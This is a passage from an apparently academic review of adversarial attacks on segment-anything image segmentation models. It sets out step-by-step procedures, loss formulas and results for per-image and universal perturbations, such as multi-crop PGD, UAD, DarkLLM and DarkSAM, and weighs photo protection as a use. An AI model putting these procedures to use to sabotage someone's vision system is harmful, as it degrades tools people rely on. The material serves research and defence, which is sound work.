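If both shifts are possible within the budget, the encoder attack produces (0, 5), because its squared length of 25 is larger than the other shift's 9. This shift leaves the mask unchanged. The shorter one would have erased it, but the loss does not depend on which number the decoder uses.

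SAM's decoder evidently uses a good deal of the embedding, since the attack removed 72% of SAM's score at a budget of one colour level. But Croce and Hein don't report the distances they reached, so it's unclear whether the images whose embeddings moved furthest also lost the most overlap. They also don't compare their attack with a prompt-based one on the same masks, which would show how much damage the attacker gives up by ignoring the decoder.

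Which numbers matter also depends on the prompt. According to *Robust SAM*, the encoder's features contribute differently to the output for clicks and for boxes. In the illustration, the decoder might use the first number for a click and the second for a box. The shift (0, 5) would then leave the click's mask unchanged but could ruin the box's mask. Distance is therefore a sensible choice for an attacker who doesn't know the prompt, since pushing all the numbers is a way to change the ones the decoder will use, but an attacker who knows the prompt has no reason to ignore that information.

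The squared distance also doesn't depend on where in the image the change occurs. An object that covers 1% of the picture corresponds to about 41 of the 4,096 cells in the embedding. Moving each of those cells by a distance of 1 adds 41 to the loss, while moving a single cell in the sky by 10 adds 100. The attack can therefore increase the loss without disturbing the object's cells, although it usually disturbs them too because the encoder exchanges information across the image.

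More recent work keeps embedding divergence and adds other losses. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, point out that a perturbation can disturb image features without changing SAM 3's final decision about an object. Their attack therefore also lowers the masks' scores and distorts their shape. When they removed one part of the loss at a time, the attack weakened most without the divergence term, although this test doesn't show what that term would achieve alone.

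Wang and colleagues divide the squared distance by the squared length of the clean embedding. For a single image, this doesn't change which perturbation is best, because the divisor is constant. In the illustration, dividing by 4 turns 25 and 9 into 6.25 and 2.25, which leaves their order unchanged. The division matters when one perturbation must work on many images, because an image with an unusually long embedding could otherwise dominate the total.

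### Crops and multi-crop PGD

SAM's segment-everything mode has a setting that takes more compute because it also runs on crops of the image and merges the results. The encoder embeds each crop separately. An attack on the whole image distorts only the whole image's embedding, so SAM may still segment objects correctly from the crops.

In some of the examples perturbed with APGD, the multi-crop mask generator still found several objects, mostly small ones, that the standard generator missed. Croce and Hein suspect that all the pixels of the perturbation act together to distort the features, so a piece of it may have less effect. The change of scale may also contribute, because SAM enlarges a crop before encoding it, which stretches the perturbation and shifts it relative to the encoder's 16 × 16 pixel patches.

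Their answer is multi-crop PGD, which trains the perturbation on crops as well as on the whole image. It repeats the following steps 100 times:

1. With a probability of 80%, select a random rectangle of the current perturbed image. Its width and height are each between 30% and 90% of the original. Otherwise, use the whole image.
2. Compute the distance between the embeddings of the perturbed and the clean version of this selection.
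3. Take a PGD step of ε/8 to increase the distance, changing only the pixels inside the selection.

A crop covers 36% of the image on average, so a typical pixel is updated in about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 49% of the steps, or roughly 49 times. It needs only eight updates in the same direction to move its perturbation from zero to the edge of the budget. Croce and Hein use ordinary PGD here because APGD compares the loss at one step with the loss at earlier steps. If each step uses a different crop, a higher loss may only mean that the new crop was easier to distort.

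Multi-crop PGD damaged the output of the multi-crop generator more than APGD did. It was also effective against the standard generator, but slightly less so than APGD. With both generators, multi-crop PGD often made SAM return many tiny masks, whereas APGD tended to leave areas blank. Croce and Hein show this with example images at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and give no average for either generator.

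The crops are a weak defence for the same reason. They help only if the attacker doesn't plan for them, and planning for them doesn't require knowing their exact positions. The user also has to run the encoder on every crop.

### One pattern for many images

The same objective can produce a universal perturbation. Croce and Hein add up the embedding divergence for n training images and look for a single δ that makes the sum large:

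L(δ) = ‖φ(x₁ + δ) − φ(x₁)‖² + … + ‖φ(xₙ + δ) − φ(xₙ)‖²

Every term is zero at δ = 0, so this version needs a non-zero start as well. Because images differ in size, Croce and Hein optimise a pattern of 1024 × 1024 pixels and stretch it to fit each photograph. For a 1500 × 2250 photograph, they stretch it by a factor of about 1.5 in one direction and 2.2 in the other.

Segment (Almost) Nothing trained the pattern on 100 random images from SA-1B, using 500 steps of PGD with a step size of 1/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each step used a random batch of ten images to keep the pattern from overfitting the training images. Each image's gradient was divided by its length before the ten were added together. Otherwise, an image with a gradient 50 times longer than the others would determine the sign of the update for most colour values by itself.

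In the segment-everything mode, the pattern worked on both training images and new ones. SAM returned almost no masks for most images, and sometimes returned many small masks that matched no object. A second set of 100 training images produced a pattern with similar effects, so the result doesn't depend on the first selection of images. At 4/255, the damage was smaller but still visible.

For a numerical test, Croce and Hein reused the 589 clicks on ADE20K. They trained new patterns on 100 other images from that dataset and cut the number of steps to 100. The clean score was again 59.86%.

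| Budget | mIoU, universal perturbation | Share of the clean score lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 58.98% | 1% |
| 2/255 | 45.09% | 25% |
| 4/255 | 20.08% | 66% |
| 8/255 | 11.24% | 81% |

A universal perturbation, optimised on other images, needs about four times the budget to do the same damage as one optimised for each image. It reduces SAM's score to 11.24% at 8/255, while the per-image attack reduces it to 11.63% at 2/255. At 1/255, or one level per colour value, the universal perturbation lowers the score by less than a point and the per-image attack lowers it by 43 points. Fitting the perturbation to the image must therefore account for nearly all of the per-image attack's damage at that budget, although Croce and Hein report no test of random noise for comparison.

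The universal version saves computation when there are many images to attack. Its 500 training steps with ten images each require 5,000 gradients, as many as 50 separate attacks of 100 steps, so it needs less computation from the 51st image on. With the shorter training for ADE20K, it needs less after ten images if the batches are the same size.

In each test, the training and test images came from the same dataset. The tests show transfer to new images of a similar kind, but they don't show whether a pattern trained on everyday scenes would work on, say, X-rays. Later universal attacks, such as *DarkSAM* (2024), also use SAM's output masks.

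### From SAM to SEEM

To test transfer to another model, Croce and Hein then gave SEEM the images carrying the universal pattern they had optimised on SAM at 8/255, with no new optimisation. Most of SEEM's labelled maps stayed stable, and a few became slightly worse. The larger of the two encoders, Focal-L, was more resistant.

SEEM itself isn't robust, since perturbations optimised on its own encoders changed its output at an eighth of that budget. The pattern from SAM evidently exploits weaknesses that SEEM's encoders don't share. Croce and Hein found this unsurprising, because perturbations tend to transfer better between similar architectures, and SAM's and SEEM's encoders compute quite different features. They didn't test whether perturbations made for individual images transfer any better.

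Because the attack transfers weakly, its main limit is access to the model, and Croce and Hein list the white-box setting as a limitation of their work. The SEEM test gives an attacker little reason to expect success with a surrogate that differs much from the target. Croce and Hein also suggest that people could protect their photographs by adding a universal perturbation before sharing them. The same limit applies there, because people can't know which model someone will run on their pictures.

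"Segment (Almost) Nothing" also acknowledges that it tested only two models and some of the possible prompts, and it never combined a box with clicks, for example. The loss was not tuned either, and more computation was expected to make the universal attack generalise better. The figures are therefore best read as the damage an attacker can do with little computation, and a longer or better-designed attack could do more. Lu and colleagues later found that pulling the features towards a target transfers between models better than only pushing them away from the clean image's features.

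## Carrying the attack to other segmentation models (Unsegment Anything)

With one click, a stranger can cut a figure out of someone's photograph and paste it into an advertisement or a misleading news picture. Lu and colleagues wanted to prevent this. The owner would add a faint perturbation before uploading the photograph, and no promptable segmentation model could then separate its objects. Since the owner knows neither the stranger's prompt nor the stranger's model, the ideal perturbation δ minimises an average over both:

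E[ IoU( f(x + δ, P), f(x, P) ) ], over prompts P and models f, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Nobody can compute this average, because it includes models the owner doesn't have. Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation (UAD) instead optimises the perturbation on the ViT-B image encoder alone. This design came from the claims that a perturbation made for one prompt fails on others, and that pulling an embedding towards a natural-looking target transfers better than pushing it away from the clean image's embedding.

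### Noise made for one prompt

Lu and colleagues attacked a picture of a black dog using four different prompts: a click on the body, a click on a paw, a box, and the text "the black dog". The clicks and the box produced similar perturbations, with shattered patterns that looked like random noise. The text produced a perturbation that followed the visible features of the picture. As described earlier, the attacks in these examples transferred poorly between text and the other prompts.

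This is a single picture, and Lu and colleagues don't name the model that produced the masks from text prompts, which the released SAM doesn't accept. If that model wasn't SAM, some of the failures may reflect a change of model as well as a change of prompt.

Better evidence comes from another group's paper, *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which optimised perturbations on clicks alone, boxes alone and a mixture of the two. Perturbations optimised for one type of prompt generalised poorly to the other, and those optimised on the mixture were the most reliable.

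### Along or off the set of natural images

Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like photographs. Lu and colleagues call this fraction the image manifold. They argue that an attack transfers better when it moves an image's embedding along the manifold, towards the embedding of another natural-looking image, than when it moves the embedding off the manifold. Both kinds of perturbation look like faint noise to a person.

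Suppose, with invented numbers, that the perturbation budget allows only one of two changes. Bending the dog's outline moves the embedding by 3 units in both the attacker's model and the other model. Adding a texture that no photograph contains moves it by 5 units in the attacker's model but only 0.5 in the other. Maximising embedding divergence in the attacker's model favours the texture, because 5 is larger than 3. If the attack instead aims for the embedding of another photograph, it favours the outline, because the texture brings the embedding no closer to that target.

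Lu and colleagues attribute this to SAM learning no categories. In a classifier, almost any departure from the original features resembles features of some other class, so pushing the features away from the original can be enough to change the label. SAM has no such classes, and an unnatural change may be only noise to a second model and have no effect on its output. A change towards a real photograph should affect every model trained on photographs in much the same way.

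They tested this on 100 images from SA-1B with two older attacks on features. Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP) pushes the features away from those of the original image, and the Activation Attack, which uses the same loss as plain PATA, pulls them towards those of another image. Both attacks changed the embedding in the source model. In a second, closely related model, the Activation Attack changed it by a similar amount, but TAP hardly changed it.

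The difference was smaller for masks. On ViT-B, the source model, the mIoU with the annotations was 63.49% after the push and 61.06% after the pull (lower means a stronger attack). The gap grew from 2.4 points on ViT-B to 4.5 points on ViT-H. This agrees with the claim, but the push was already the weaker attack on the source model. The comparison also doesn't include Croce and Hein's attack, which uses the same general idea with a different optimiser and more steps.

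Later results suggest that an attack can push the embedding away from the clean one and still transfer well. Liu and colleagues' region-guided attack presumably did only this when run without its target map. With momentum and altered copies of the image, it reduced mIoU on ViT-H to 33.22%, far below the 68.96% under UAD at the same budget. A natural target may help, but varying the image during the optimisation helped much more.

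### A target that the perturbation can imitate

A randomly chosen target photograph may have outlines similar to the original's, so UAD makes its target by deforming the original. The deformed copy keeps natural textures and parts of objects, but their outlines are in different places.

The deformation is a flow field, a grid of arrows that sets the direction and distance each pixel moves. An arrow pointing 2.5 columns to the right moves a pixel from column 100 to column 102.5. No such column exists, so interpolation spreads the pixel's colour over the neighbouring positions. Interpolation also makes the picture change gradually as the arrows change, so gradient descent can adjust them.

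Three losses guide the arrows:

L = L(deformation) + λ₁ · L(control) + λ₂ · L(fidelity)

The deformation loss is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Lowering it makes the copy less like the original. With one flow field, SSIM soon reached zero and the deformation stalled, so Lu and colleagues optimise several fields at once and take a different part of the picture from each. The result is a patchwork of warped and shifted pieces.

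The control loss keeps the pieces recognisable by penalising pixels that move differently from their neighbours or from the average. Two neighbours that move by (5, 0) and (5, 1) add 1 to the neighbour penalty, while two that move by (5, 0) and (−5, 0) add 10. Without this loss, the pieces deformed into shapes that would not appear in a photograph.

The fidelity loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the copy and a trial adversarial image, so it is lower for copies that a small perturbation can imitate. Suppose two copies differ equally from the original, but the trial image reaches a similarity of 0.8 with copy A and 0.5 with copy B. Their fidelity losses are 0.2 and 0.5, so UAD favours copy A.

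The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Deform the photograph with the current arrows.
2. Start from the original photograph and take four PGD steps of 2/255 towards the copy's embedding, just enough to reach the edge of the budget.
3. Compute the three losses, using the result of step 2 as the trial image, and adjust the arrows.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there have been 40 rounds, then fix the deformed copy as the target.
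5. Start again from the original photograph and take 40 PGD steps towards the target's embedding.

(The published listing begins with arrows of length zero. As with Croce and Hein's attack at the clean image, there is then no gradient to follow, so a working version presumably needs a small displacement to start.)

The main text's formula for step 5 also pushes the embedding away from the clean one, as Liu and colleagues' loss does, but the published listing includes only the pull. If the experiments followed the formula, UAD both pulls and pushes, so its results can't show that pulling alone is better.

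UAD also needs more computation. It takes 240 gradients, five in each of 40 rounds (four for the trial image and one for the arrows) and 40 in the final attack, compared with 40 for pulling the image towards a ready-made photograph. Lu and colleagues chose four trial steps as a compromise, because using 40 brought the final embedding only slightly closer to the target, while omitting the trial left it clearly further away. They measured this on embeddings and give no mIoU for versions of UAD without one of the losses.

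### From ViT-B to larger encoders

Lu and colleagues optimised every perturbation on ViT-B with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with clicks and boxes on 1,000 SA-1B images. The table gives the mIoU with the annotations, except in the last column, which gives the share of masks on ViT-H whose overlap fell below 50%. Higher values in that column mean a stronger attack. ILPD is a refined version of TAP.

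| Attack | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | FastSAM | Masks below 50%, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM, many clicks | 68.07% | 77.14% | 78.71% | 38.13% | 12.93% |
| TAP (push) | 63.49% | 75.12% | 77.36% | 37.67% | 14.55% |
| ILPD (push) | 63.21% | 75.17% | 77.52% | 37.84% | 14.37% |
| Plain PATA (pull) | 61.06% | 70.70% | 72.87% | 32.64% | 19.13% |
| UAD | 51.53% | 66.07% | 68.96% | 28.83% | 23.42% |

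UAD is the strongest attack on all four models, and it also led at budgets of 4/255, 12/255 and 16/255. But its advantage over plain PATA shrinks from 9.5 points on ViT-B to 3.9 on ViT-H. More than three quarters of the masks on ViT-H still overlap the annotation by at least half. Without scores for clean images, the table ranks the attacks but doesn't show how much each one reduced SAM's accuracy.

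UAD is weak against ViT-H even with full access to the encoder. When Lu and colleagues optimised it on ViT-H itself, the mIoU was still 63.31%, less than six points below the score for a perturbation made on ViT-B. Most of UAD's limited effect on ViT-H therefore seems to survive the change of encoder, so the high score there is not good evidence of a failure to transfer.

Using two source models strengthened the attack mainly on those two models. Adding ViT-L to ViT-B as a source lowered the mIoU on ViT-L from 66.07% to 59.67%, but the attack had then already used ViT-L. On ViT-H, which neither version of the attack had used, the mIoU fell by only 0.6 points.

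Adding momentum, random changes to the input, or both weakened UAD on all three SAM encoders, which surprised Lu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, later obtained large gains from momentum and a wider range of input changes.

The results don't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from Attack-SAM's last place, that attacks on the encoder always transfer better than attacks on masks. T-RA, which optimises on masks, left only 9.34% on ViT-H at the same budget, although that test used clicks in a known rectangle and measured the result against SAM's clean masks.

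### FastSAM and SEEM

FastSAM is the only model in the table with a different architecture. *Fast Segment Anything* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaced SAM's transformer with a convolutional network, YOLOv8-seg, and trained it on 2% of SA-1B. FastSAM first segments every object in the image, then uses the prompt to choose among the finished masks. If a perturbation stops the first stage from segmenting an object correctly, no prompt can recover it.

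Lu and colleagues suggest that FastSAM's mIoU was only 28.83% under UAD because its limited training data made it fragile, but the model may also have scored poorly without an attack. On clean images from six other datasets, *Looking Locally* (2025) found an average overlap of 47.64% for the larger version of FastSAM, against 64.05% for SAM's ViT-B. Zhao and colleagues themselves found FastSAM's masks of small objects too coarse, and SA-1B images contain many small objects.

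Comparing UAD with the other attacks gives a rough lower bound on its effect. FastSAM scores 9.3 points lower under UAD than under Attack-SAM, so UAD must lower the score by at least that much unless Attack-SAM improved the masks. This is evidence that UAD transfers to another architecture, but much weaker evidence than the raw score appears to be.

Example images, attacked with a budget of 12/255, also show the effect of the deformation. When Lu and colleagues gave FastSAM an attacked photograph of a statue and the word "marble", it selected background in the place where the deformed copy had part of the statue.

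UAD didn't transfer to SEEM, which had also largely resisted the pattern Croce and Hein made using SAM. Lu and colleagues attribute this to SEEM's training on images with labelled categories, which they say gives its features category information that SAM's lack. They propose adding a loss on those category features but did not test one. Training data may matter as much as architecture, since UAD had at least some effect on FastSAM, which shares SAM's data but not its architecture.

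### A loss on masks that transfers (DarkLLM)

Sun and colleagues returned to attacking masks. In DarkLLM, a small language model takes an instruction such as "Make the segmentation model fail to segment this image" and passes a vector to a second network, which generates the perturbation. This second network receives only the vector and random numbers, not the image, so, unlike UAD, it can't fit the perturbation to the image.

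During training, the attack applies several prompts P₁ to P_N to each image, both clicks and boxes, and minimises

L = (1/N) · Σ BCE( f(x + δ, Pⱼ), 0 )

where f gives SAM's scores and BCE is binary cross-entropy, here measured against an empty mask. More prompts made the attack stronger, and Sun and colleagues settled on eight as a good balance between strength and cost.

For one pixel with score y, this loss is log(1 + eʸ), and its gradient is SAM's predicted probability that the pixel is in the mask. The gradient is almost exactly 1 at a score of 12, 0.95 at 3, and only 0.02 at −4. BCE therefore pushes about equally on every pixel in the mask and very little on most of the background. Squared error with a target of −10 pushes 1.7 times as hard on a score of 12 as on a score of 3.

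That difference may matter for transfer because another encoder can produce a similar mask with scores of different sizes. Sun and colleagues argue that squared error fits the perturbation to one encoder's particular score sizes. In their tests, perturbations made with BCE transferred from ViT-B to ViT-H much better than those made with squared error or two similar losses.

DarkLLM lowers the loss for an empty mask, whereas Huang and colleagues attack SAM's training loss. With DarkLLM's approach, object pixels with high scores keep nearly the full gradient.

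The next table gives the mIoU with the ADE20K annotations at a budget of 10/255. Sun and colleagues optimised the baselines on ViT-B, while DarkLLM used ViT-B and MobileSAM.

| Attack | ViT-B, click | ViT-H, click | SAM 2, click | ViT-B, box | ViT-H, box | SAM 2, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 72.8% | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Attack-SAM | 46.8% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
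| PATA | 44.0% | 48.7% | 53.0% | 68.8% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| UAD | 42.7% | 48.0% | 52.6% | 68.3% | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| DarkLLM | 2.9% | 21.5% | 20.2% | 27.4% | 46.9% | 49.5% |

With click prompts, DarkLLM lowers the score by 47 points on ViT-B, 32 on ViT-H and 37 on the largest version of SAM 2. The ViT-B result doesn't test transfer, because the attack used that encoder's gradients. ViT-H is not a fully independent target, because the encoder of MobileSAM, the other surrogate, learned to copy it, as *RepViT-SAM* (2023) describes. The attack also transferred to ViT-H with ViT-B as the only surrogate, but adding MobileSAM made it stronger. The SAM 2 result is better evidence of transfer, because neither surrogate comes from SAM 2.

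The baselines look surprisingly weak. With full access to ViT-B, Attack-SAM lowers its score on click prompts by only 3.5 points, and UAD by only 7.6. On other images from ADE20K, Croce and Hein's attack lowered ViT-H's score by 43 points with a tenth of this budget. The table is therefore better evidence that DarkLLM's attack transfers than that it beats earlier attacks by such a wide margin.

UAD also beats DarkLLM in some tests that are not in the table. For clicks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, UAD leaves 13.1% on ViT-L and 16.0% on ViT-H, while DarkLLM leaves 18.6% and 19.2%. These results contradict Sun and colleagues' claim that DarkLLM outperforms UAD on every model, dataset and type of prompt.

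In example images, DarkLLM still failed on ViT-H when the user drew a box around an object of one plain colour, such as an orange. Sun and colleagues suspect that the box gives the model enough information about the object's position to segment it despite the attack.

### Protection after upload

Lu and colleagues expect owners to use UAD on pictures they post to public websites, many of which resize and compress images, but they don't test whether it survives either. Resizing can cancel a perturbation. For example, if four neighbouring values change by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels and a website averages them into one pixel, that pixel doesn't change. Compression discards fine detail, which may include part of the perturbation. Sun and colleagues tested DarkLLM on ViT-H under five strengths of brightness and contrast change, and SAM's score stayed well below its clean level. Unlike resizing,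 though, those changes don't mix neighbouring pixels.

The protection can also weaken over time, because an owner can't update copies that others have already downloaded and a stranger can wait for a better model. In the DarkLLM experiments, UAD lowered SAM 2's score on ADE20K by less than five points with click prompts and less than two with box prompts. A stranger can also try several prompts and needs only one to produce a good mask.

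Lu and colleagues consider an alternative, an agreement by the publishers of segmentation models not to segment protected pictures. They expect it to be hard to enforce, and it wouldn't affect models already on people's own computers.

Protective perturbations have other uses. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of the field, lists many that aim to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style. *UnSeg* (2024) protects chosen objects from use as training data for segmentation models. Its noise is meant to make the picture useless for training, so it targets models not yet trained, whereas UAD targets a trained model that someone else controls.

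## One perturbation for every image (SAM Meets UAP and DarkSAM)

Once an attacker has a universal perturbation, applying it to a new picture takes one addition per colour value and no neural network. They can therefore perturb frames from a live camera, or give the pattern to someone who has neither SAM nor a graphics card. The pattern can also be the starting point for a per-image attack, as in later work on models fine-tuned from SAM.

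A universal perturbation is harder to find because a change that damages one image may do nothing to the next. In the linear model from Goodfellow and colleagues, moving all n inputs by ε in the right directions changes the output by ε · m · n. Suppose the weights all have the same size but their signs differ from image to image, and a fixed pattern has the right sign for a share p of the colour values. Its effect is then

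ε · m · n · (2p − 1)

At p = 50% the pattern has no more effect than random noise, and at 55% it has a tenth of the effect of a perturbation made for the image. Croce and Hein's universal pattern needed about four times the budget of their per-image attack, a ratio that corresponds to p = 62.5% in this model.

### A mask loss that fails on new images

In *SAM Meets UAP*, a preprint first posted in 2023, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began by adapting Attack-SAM. They still pushed SAM's output away from the clean mask, but used a different training image at every step to keep the perturbation from overfitting to one image. They tested the perturbation on 100 other SA-1B images with random clicks and a budget of 10/255. The table gives the mIoU between SAM's masks on the attacked and clean images, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The last row shows the method they developed instead.

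| Perturbation | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 86.97% |
| Mask loss, one fixed image, tested on that image | 0.0% |
| Mask loss, new image at every step | 59.50% |
| Contrastive loss | 15.01% |

The mask loss erased the masks completely when attacking a single image. When the images changed, it did better than noise but left most of the overlap between the attacked and clean masks. Han and colleagues call this approach image-centric because each step compares an attacked image with its own clean version. They suspect it fails because the goal changes whenever the image does.

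### Treating the perturbation as an image

Their alternative feeds the perturbation to SAM's encoder by itself, as if it were a picture. The training method, contrastive learning, normally teaches an encoder to give two versions of one image similar embeddings and different images dissimilar ones. Here the encoder stays fixed and the attacker adjusts the perturbation. The attack proceeds as follows:

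1. Encode 100 ordinary photographs and store their embeddings. These are the negatives.
2. Encode the perturbation δ alone. This embedding is the anchor, q.
3. Add a photograph to δ and encode the sum. This embedding is the positive, k₊.
4. Change δ so that the anchor moves closer to the positive and away from the negatives, and keep δ within the budget.
5. Return to step 2 with another photograph.

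The attacker computes the negatives' embeddings only once because SAM's weights don't change during the attack. Ordinary contrastive learning has to refresh its stored embeddings because the encoder keeps changing.

The loss is InfoNCE, a standard choice in contrastive learning:

L = −log [ exp(q · k₊/τ) / ( exp(q · k₊/τ) + exp(q · k₁/τ) + … + exp(q · k_K/τ) ) ]

The vectors k₁ to k_K are the K negatives. All embeddings have length one, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The temperature τ, 0.1 by default, controls how much the loss concentrates on the negatives most similar to the anchor.

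Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.87 with the positive and 0.34 with each of 100 negatives. The positive contributes e^8.7, or about 6,003, and the negatives together contribute about 2,996, so the loss is −log(6,003/8,999), or 0.40. If all the similarities were equal, the loss would be log 101, or about 4.6.

The photograph in step 3 has a weight of 1, so the positive is an attacked photograph, x + δ. The loss therefore pulls the embedding of every attacked photograph towards the embedding of the perturbation alone. All images share this target, which moves as δ changes, whereas PATA pulls an embedding towards that of a fixed photograph.

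Han and colleagues measured how similar the embeddings were after training:

| Pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Perturbation alone and perturbation plus photograph | 0.87 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 0.55 |
| Attacked photograph and its clean version | 0.40 |
| Perturbation alone and unrelated photograph | 0.34 |

The attacked and clean versions of a photograph have less similar embeddings in SAM's encoder than two unrelated photographs normally do. The attack thus changes the embedding a lot, although its loss never compares an image with its clean version. The first row shows that the perturbation largely determines the embedding, while the photograph acts more like noise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues had found the opposite for perturbations made for a single image, which behave like noise on their own.

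The similarity of 0.55 between unrelated photographs suggests that SAM's embeddings share some features whatever the picture shows. Han and colleagues think the negatives help the perturbation cancel these shared features. The similarity of 0.34 is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Which parts of the contrastive loss matter

The choice of positive has the largest effect. Han and colleagues tried several ways of altering the perturbation in step 3:

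| Alteration | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Crop and resize | 85.11% |
| Add random noise | 81.14% |
| Cut out a patch | 75.48% |
| Shift the colours | 61.64% |
| Add a photograph | 15.01% |

A pattern trained with cropping is barely stronger than random noise. This makes sense because the attacker adds the pattern whole and in place, so surviving cropping gives it no advantage. Only the last alteration trains the pattern under the conditions of the actual attack.

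The number of negatives matters too. The mIoU was 38.91% with one stored photograph, 19.88% with ten and 15.01% with 100. Even one negative was enough to beat the mask loss, but no run omitted the negatives, so their full contribution is unknown.

The default settings were not quite the best. Giving the added photograph a weight of 1.2 lowered the mIoU to 14.21%, and raising the temperature to 1 lowered it to 13.48%. At the lowest temperature, the attack barely worked, with an mIoU of 64.61%. A very low temperature makes the loss depend almost entirely on the most similar negative, which is much like having only a few negatives.

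All these figures are for clicks. For boxes, Han and colleagues give no figures, only example images, in which the masks grew and their edges blurred, while the masks for clicks shrank. They guess that the perturbation makes scores inside and outside the object more alike, so a click's mask merges into the large background while a box's mask spreads.

### Merging ten prompts into one target

DarkSAM, presented at NeurIPS 2024, again computes its loss on masks. The main difficulty is that one photograph has many correct masks. In a picture of a can and a spoon, a perturbation trained with clicks on the can may leave the spoon's mask intact.

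*DarkSAM* addresses this with a "shadow target". For each training image, it merges the masks from ten random prompts, either all clicks or all boxes, into one map of the picture's main contents. Pixels in the merged map count as foreground and the rest as background.

The spatial part of the loss tries to reverse the two. With yᵢ for SAM's score at pixel i of the attacked image, it is, up to constant factors,

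L(spatial) = Σ (yᵢ + 1)² over the foreground + Σ (yᵢ − 1)² over the background

A foreground pixel with a score of 12 contributes 169, and a background pixel at −10 contributes 121. DarkSAM lowers the foreground score. It also raises the background score, which ClipMSE would leave alone, to make the background look like an object and further disrupt SAM's segmentation.

(The paper's text takes the division into foreground and background from the attacked image, while its listing computes it from the clean image before the optimisation begins. The listing is more plausible. Otherwise a pixel that had just left the mask would count as background, and the loss would push it back in.)

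A perfect solution would make SAM output an inverted mask, which selects everything except the object, but in the example images the masks are almost empty. Both results give an mIoU near zero, so the scores below don't show which is more common.

DarkSAM's attack grew stronger as the number of prompts rose from one to ten, then weaker as it rose towards 100. DarkSAM suggests that many random clicks may add redundant information. SAM also returns a mask for sky, road or wall if a click lands there, so 100 merged masks may cover nearly the whole picture and leave little background. Attack-SAM doesn't have this problem because it adds up a separate loss for each click, and it continued to improve up to 400 clicks.

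### A frequency term that doesn't depend on SAM

The second part of DarkSAM's loss follows from earlier evidence that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. A wavelet transform separates an image into coarse and fine components. In its simplest form, averages of neighbouring pixels give the coarse part and differences between them give the fine part. DarkSAM tries to preserve the coarse part, which carries shape, and change the fine part, which carries texture:

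L(frequency) = ‖coarse(x + δ) − coarse(x)‖² − 0.01 · ‖fine(x + δ) − fine(x)‖²

The attack minimises L(spatial) + 0.1 · L(frequency).

The wavelet transform is linear, so coarse(x + δ) equals coarse(x) + coarse(δ), and likewise for the fine part. Apart from clipping at black and white, the photograph cancels out:

L(frequency) = ‖coarse(δ)‖² − 0.01 · ‖fine(δ)‖²

This term only favours fine-grained patterns over smooth ones, and it doesn't depend on the picture or on SAM. For example, the simplest transform puts a checkerboard of +8 and −8 levels entirely in the fine part and a uniform shift of +8 entirely in the coarse part.

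Its weight also looks very small. The attack scales colours from 0 to 1, so a budget of 10/255 allows a mean squared change of at most 0.0015, which the factor of 0.1 reduces to 0.00015. By comparison, an average error of one unit in SAM's scores adds about 1 to the loss. A term's size doesn't fully determine its influence on the gradient, but this one would probably have little effect. According to *DarkSAM*, it nevertheless improved transfer to other image sets.

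The attack may work less well if a website resizes the picture, because it relies mostly on fine patterns. It withstood changes in brightness and contrast, but the team did not test it against resizing.

### New images and new types of prompt

DarkSAM trained each pattern on 100 images from one dataset and tested it on 2,000 images from each of ADE20K, MS-COCO (everyday scenes), Cityscapes and SA-1B. The experiments used ViT-B and a budget of 10/255. The table gives the mIoU between SAM's masks and the annotations when both the attack and the test used clicks.

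| Training images | ADE20K | MS-COCO | Cityscapes | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.39% | 62.79% | 50.70% | 77.21% |
| ADE20K | 0.43% | 3.21% | 0.02% | 5.81% |
| MS-COCO | 0.42% | 1.16% | 0.76% | 2.46% |
| Cityscapes | 10.54% | 22.23% | 0.07% | 22.11% |
| SA-1B | 0.24% | 0.91% | 0.04% | 0.14% |

Croce and Hein tested transfer only to new images from the training dataset. Here the patterns also work on images from other datasets, which matters because an attacker rarely has the user's own pictures. Patterns trained on Cityscapes transfer worst, probably because that dataset contains only street scenes.

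DarkSAM describes SA-1B, SAM's own training data, as an especially good source of training images, which is true for clicks but not for boxes. When boxes were used for both training and testing, the pattern from SA-1B left an average of 14.6% across the four datasets, while the one from MS-COCO left only 3.9%.

Changing the type of prompt weakens the attack more than changing the dataset. The next table averages over the four training datasets.

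| Prompts in training | Prompts in the test | ADE20K | MS-COCO | Cityscapes | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Clicks | 2.91% | 6.88% | 0.22% | 7.63% |
| Boxes | Clicks | 8.20% | 16.83% | 1.42% | 11.28% |
| No attack | Boxes | 74.59% | 79.00% | 64.60% | 89.41% |
| Boxes | Boxes | 10.15% | 16.88% | 3.28% | 11.33% |
| Clicks | Boxes | 45.72% | 56.70% | 11.00% | 45.28% |

Patterns trained on boxes work almost as well on clicks, but with patterns trained on clicks, SAM keeps more than half of its score for boxes on three of the four datasets. DarkSAM suggests that boxes describe the object more completely. A box also gives SAM the object's rough boundaries, so a pattern that defeats boxes has overcome more information than a click provides.

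Mixing clicks and boxes largely removes the weakness. With five of each per image, the attack left 0.90% for clicks and 1.54% for boxes on ADE20K.

### Other encoders and later models

The evidence for transfer between models is weaker. Patterns made on SAM also worked on HQ-SAM and on PerSAM, a version of SAM that learns to find a particular object from one example. But all three models used a ViT-B encoder, so they were closely related. For transfer between ViT-B and ViT-L, DarkSAM shows only example images.

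ViT-L is harder to attack even directly. Patterns trained on ADE20K or SA-1B lowered its score for clicks by 24 to 49 points, compared with 51 to 77 points on ViT-B. (The paper calls these drops "attack success rates", but they are differences in mIoU rather than shares of masks destroyed.)

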